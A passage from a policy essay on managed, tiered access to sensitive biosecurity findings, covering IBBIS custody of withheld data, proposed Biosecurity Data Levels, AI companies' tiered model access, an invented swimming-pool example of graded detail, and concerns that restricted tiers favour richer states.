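The *Science* paper is also the best working example of managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, keeps the paper's sensitive data and computer code, which were held back from the journal. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. According to Microsoft, researchers who want access must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

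Under the arrangement, IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the work. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the programme would not depend on annual fundraising. Nobody had made such provisions for the H5N1 papers in 2012. Microsoft believes that before this arrangement, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

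Microsoft designed and paid for the scheme, and its description is better evidence that the plan is sensible than that it has worked well. A non-disclosure agreement also offers limited protection, because a court might enforce it against a university researcher in the same country but would have much more trouble enforcing it against a foreign government's employee.

Still, the division of material is a useful model. Readers of *Science* learn the conclusion, and a smaller number of specialists can check the evidence. The Advisory Mechanism could likewise publish its finding and deposit the supporting analysis with a custodian, who would let independent laboratories check it. Far fewer people would see the analysis than if it were sent to every government as an annex.

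Proposals for a custodian have taken several forms. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) proposed that repositories store records of all synthetic genes and that people search them only in emergencies. That protects the records very well, but a scientific committee needs somebody to examine its evidence before an emergency. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access to AI tools for biology, based on the risk of each tool and on checks of each user. NTI adds that managed access makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool after they get it.

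### Grading biological data by risk

A custodian has to decide how strictly to protect each item. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade new virus data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What an AI model might learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with a record of use |
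| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals spread, survive or escape detection | Proof of the user's identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How possible pandemic viruses could become worse than known ones | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

The evidence for controlling such data is early but fairly direct. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that two biological AI models did worse on virus problems when their developers left certain viral data out of training. One of the models improved when researchers later trained it on that kind of data. The boundaries between the levels have weaker support. The scheme assumes that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, yet some models already make useful predictions from sequences.

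At the higher levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they would send their program to the data and receive only results that a checker has approved, so the data never leave. England's OpenSAFELY service lets researchers study health records this way. Most of a treaty report is prose, which a reader can remember, so this method would protect the data behind a finding much better than the finding itself.

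Several of the proposed rules would suit a BWC custodian even if it held no data on viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions, a neutral body that neither funds the scientists nor opposes them, a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. They base these proposals on experience at NIH, where committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data and applicants have complained of arbitrary refusals. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing does the most good then.

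Grading works only if most material stays in the lowest grade. In March 2026 an American federation of behavioural and brain science societies (FABBS, 2026) criticised a draft NIH policy for treating all types of controlled data alike, whatever their risk to privacy. NIH had based the policy on rules meant for threats to national security, but few of the datasets came close to that level of risk. A BWC custodian could easily restrict too much as well, because people rarely blame an official for withholding a harmless table.

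### What tiered access to AI models adds

AI companies have begun to give different users different versions of the same product. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model with different safeguards as Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is restricted. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had introduced three levels of access for security teams, so that each team could request only the access its work required.

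OpenAI asks applicants to a similar programme for biologists (*Trusted access for biology research*) to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. The last test would also suit a BWC custodian, because it is easier to check whether a vaccine institute normally works on vaccines than whether one of its employees has good intentions.

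The restrictions can also loosen quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version of such a model less than three months after limiting access to a handful of organisations. Safeguards for the dangerous subjects made this possible. A committee can similarly publish a safer wording of a restricted finding, but it can't put a filter on the original text.

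The comparison also fails because nobody can monitor how 190 governments use an annex, or take it back from one of them. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. It can also close an account that looks suspicious.

### One finding at four levels of detail

An invented example shows how the choice of detail relates to the choice of readers. Suppose a country's health ministry licenses swimming pools, and experts have discovered that pranksters could close them with a harmless dye. The dye makes the water look full of algae, so staff have to shut the pool until they identify the substance.

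| Level of detail | What the experts write | What the ministry gains | What a prankster gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General concern | New products could make swimming pools easier to disrupt. | Almost nothing, since it doesn't know what to buy or whom to warn | A vague idea |
| 2. Change, date and response | From next summer, shops will sell a harmless dye that looks like algae in water. Pools should stock a test that tells them apart, and wholesalers should record large orders. | A deadline, a budget item and two measures to take | The knowledge that it will work, and roughly when |
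| 3. Route and obstacle | Of the six dyes on sale, only the one for theatre costumes survives chlorine. It sinks within an hour unless the water keeps moving. | The name of the product that the test must detect | No need to try five useless dyes, and a clear problem to solve |
| 4. Method | The brand, the amount for each size of pool and a way to stop the dye sinking. | Nothing it can use | Complete instructions |

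The ministry gains most from the step between the first and second levels. An unskilled prankster gains most from the fourth level, but a skilled one may need only the third, and an AI system could help less skilled people work out the rest. The second level also carries some risk, because it tells pranksters who had never thought of dye that it works. If nobody would buy the test, the experts would do better to say nothing.

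The third level contains the dye's name and the fact that it sinks. The companies that make pool tests need the name so they know which dye to look for. Nobody on the defending side needs to know that it sinks, because the experts can account for that when they estimate how soon the trick will become practical. An annex for all States Parties would disclose both facts to 190 governments, although perhaps only three companies need the name. A custodian could give the name to those companies and withhold the rest.

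Wholesalers are a harder problem. Publicly asking them to record orders for the costume dye would reveal the secret. The request could cover all six dyes, as the OPCW hid particular nerve agents among broad chemical families, but wholesalers would then keep many useless records. In biology, requests that broad could be a heavy burden.

The experts also have to defend their claim. A sceptical ministry may refuse to pay for tests if two sentences are its only evidence, and someone with no stake in the result should test the dye. One or two independent laboratories could apply to the custodian for access to the fourth level and publish whether they agree with the claim.

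### Whether restricted tiers favour rich states

The main political objection to screening readers is that it tends to favor those who already have the most resources. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, which considers their biosafety and security controls. The International Science Council cites a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries lacked national measures to oversee dual-use research. These criteria are reasonable, but a good laboratory in one of those countries might have trouble proving that it was a safe recipient.

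A custodian for the BWC would have to obey the law of the country where it kept its files, and that law could restrict access to them. Export controls, for example, interrupted access to Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5. When the controls ended, the company restored access to a set of American organisations with the US government's approval. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations, while the company worked with the US government to admit others at home and abroad. Many States Parties would find it intolerable if one government could cut off their access to a report they had helped to pay for.

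Cost can have the same effect. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, argues that the need for approval and a large budget widened the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity. Even if a BWC custodian charged nothing, applying and meeting its security conditions would take staff that small laboratories don't have.

One reply is that restriction does little harm if the public report contains everything a government needs to act. In the swimming pool example, a poor country with only the second level can buy the same test as a rich one. This is the strongest reply, but the objection is correct if the experts get into the habit of putting the useful recommendations in the restricted part.

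Another option is to make the access rules fair and help people meet them. Fixed deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a neutral body would protect applicants from a custodian's prejudices. Identical rules can still produce very unequal results, so Bloomfield and colleagues also want public money for a shared secure platform that small laboratories could use. The BWC's proposed cooperation mechanism could support something similar, since its draft aims include training and equipment for laboratories. But the money would come from voluntary contributions, and the states that most wanted the restrictions might not offer to pay.

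Supporters of restriction can also argue that full publication affects states unequally. A country with vaccine factories and good disease surveillance can turn a published detail into a defence within months, while one without them mostly gets the added risk. This is true, but it would be more convincing coming from the governments at risk than from those with the factories. States Parties could give the governments at risk a real say by reserving seats for them on the committee that approves applicants.
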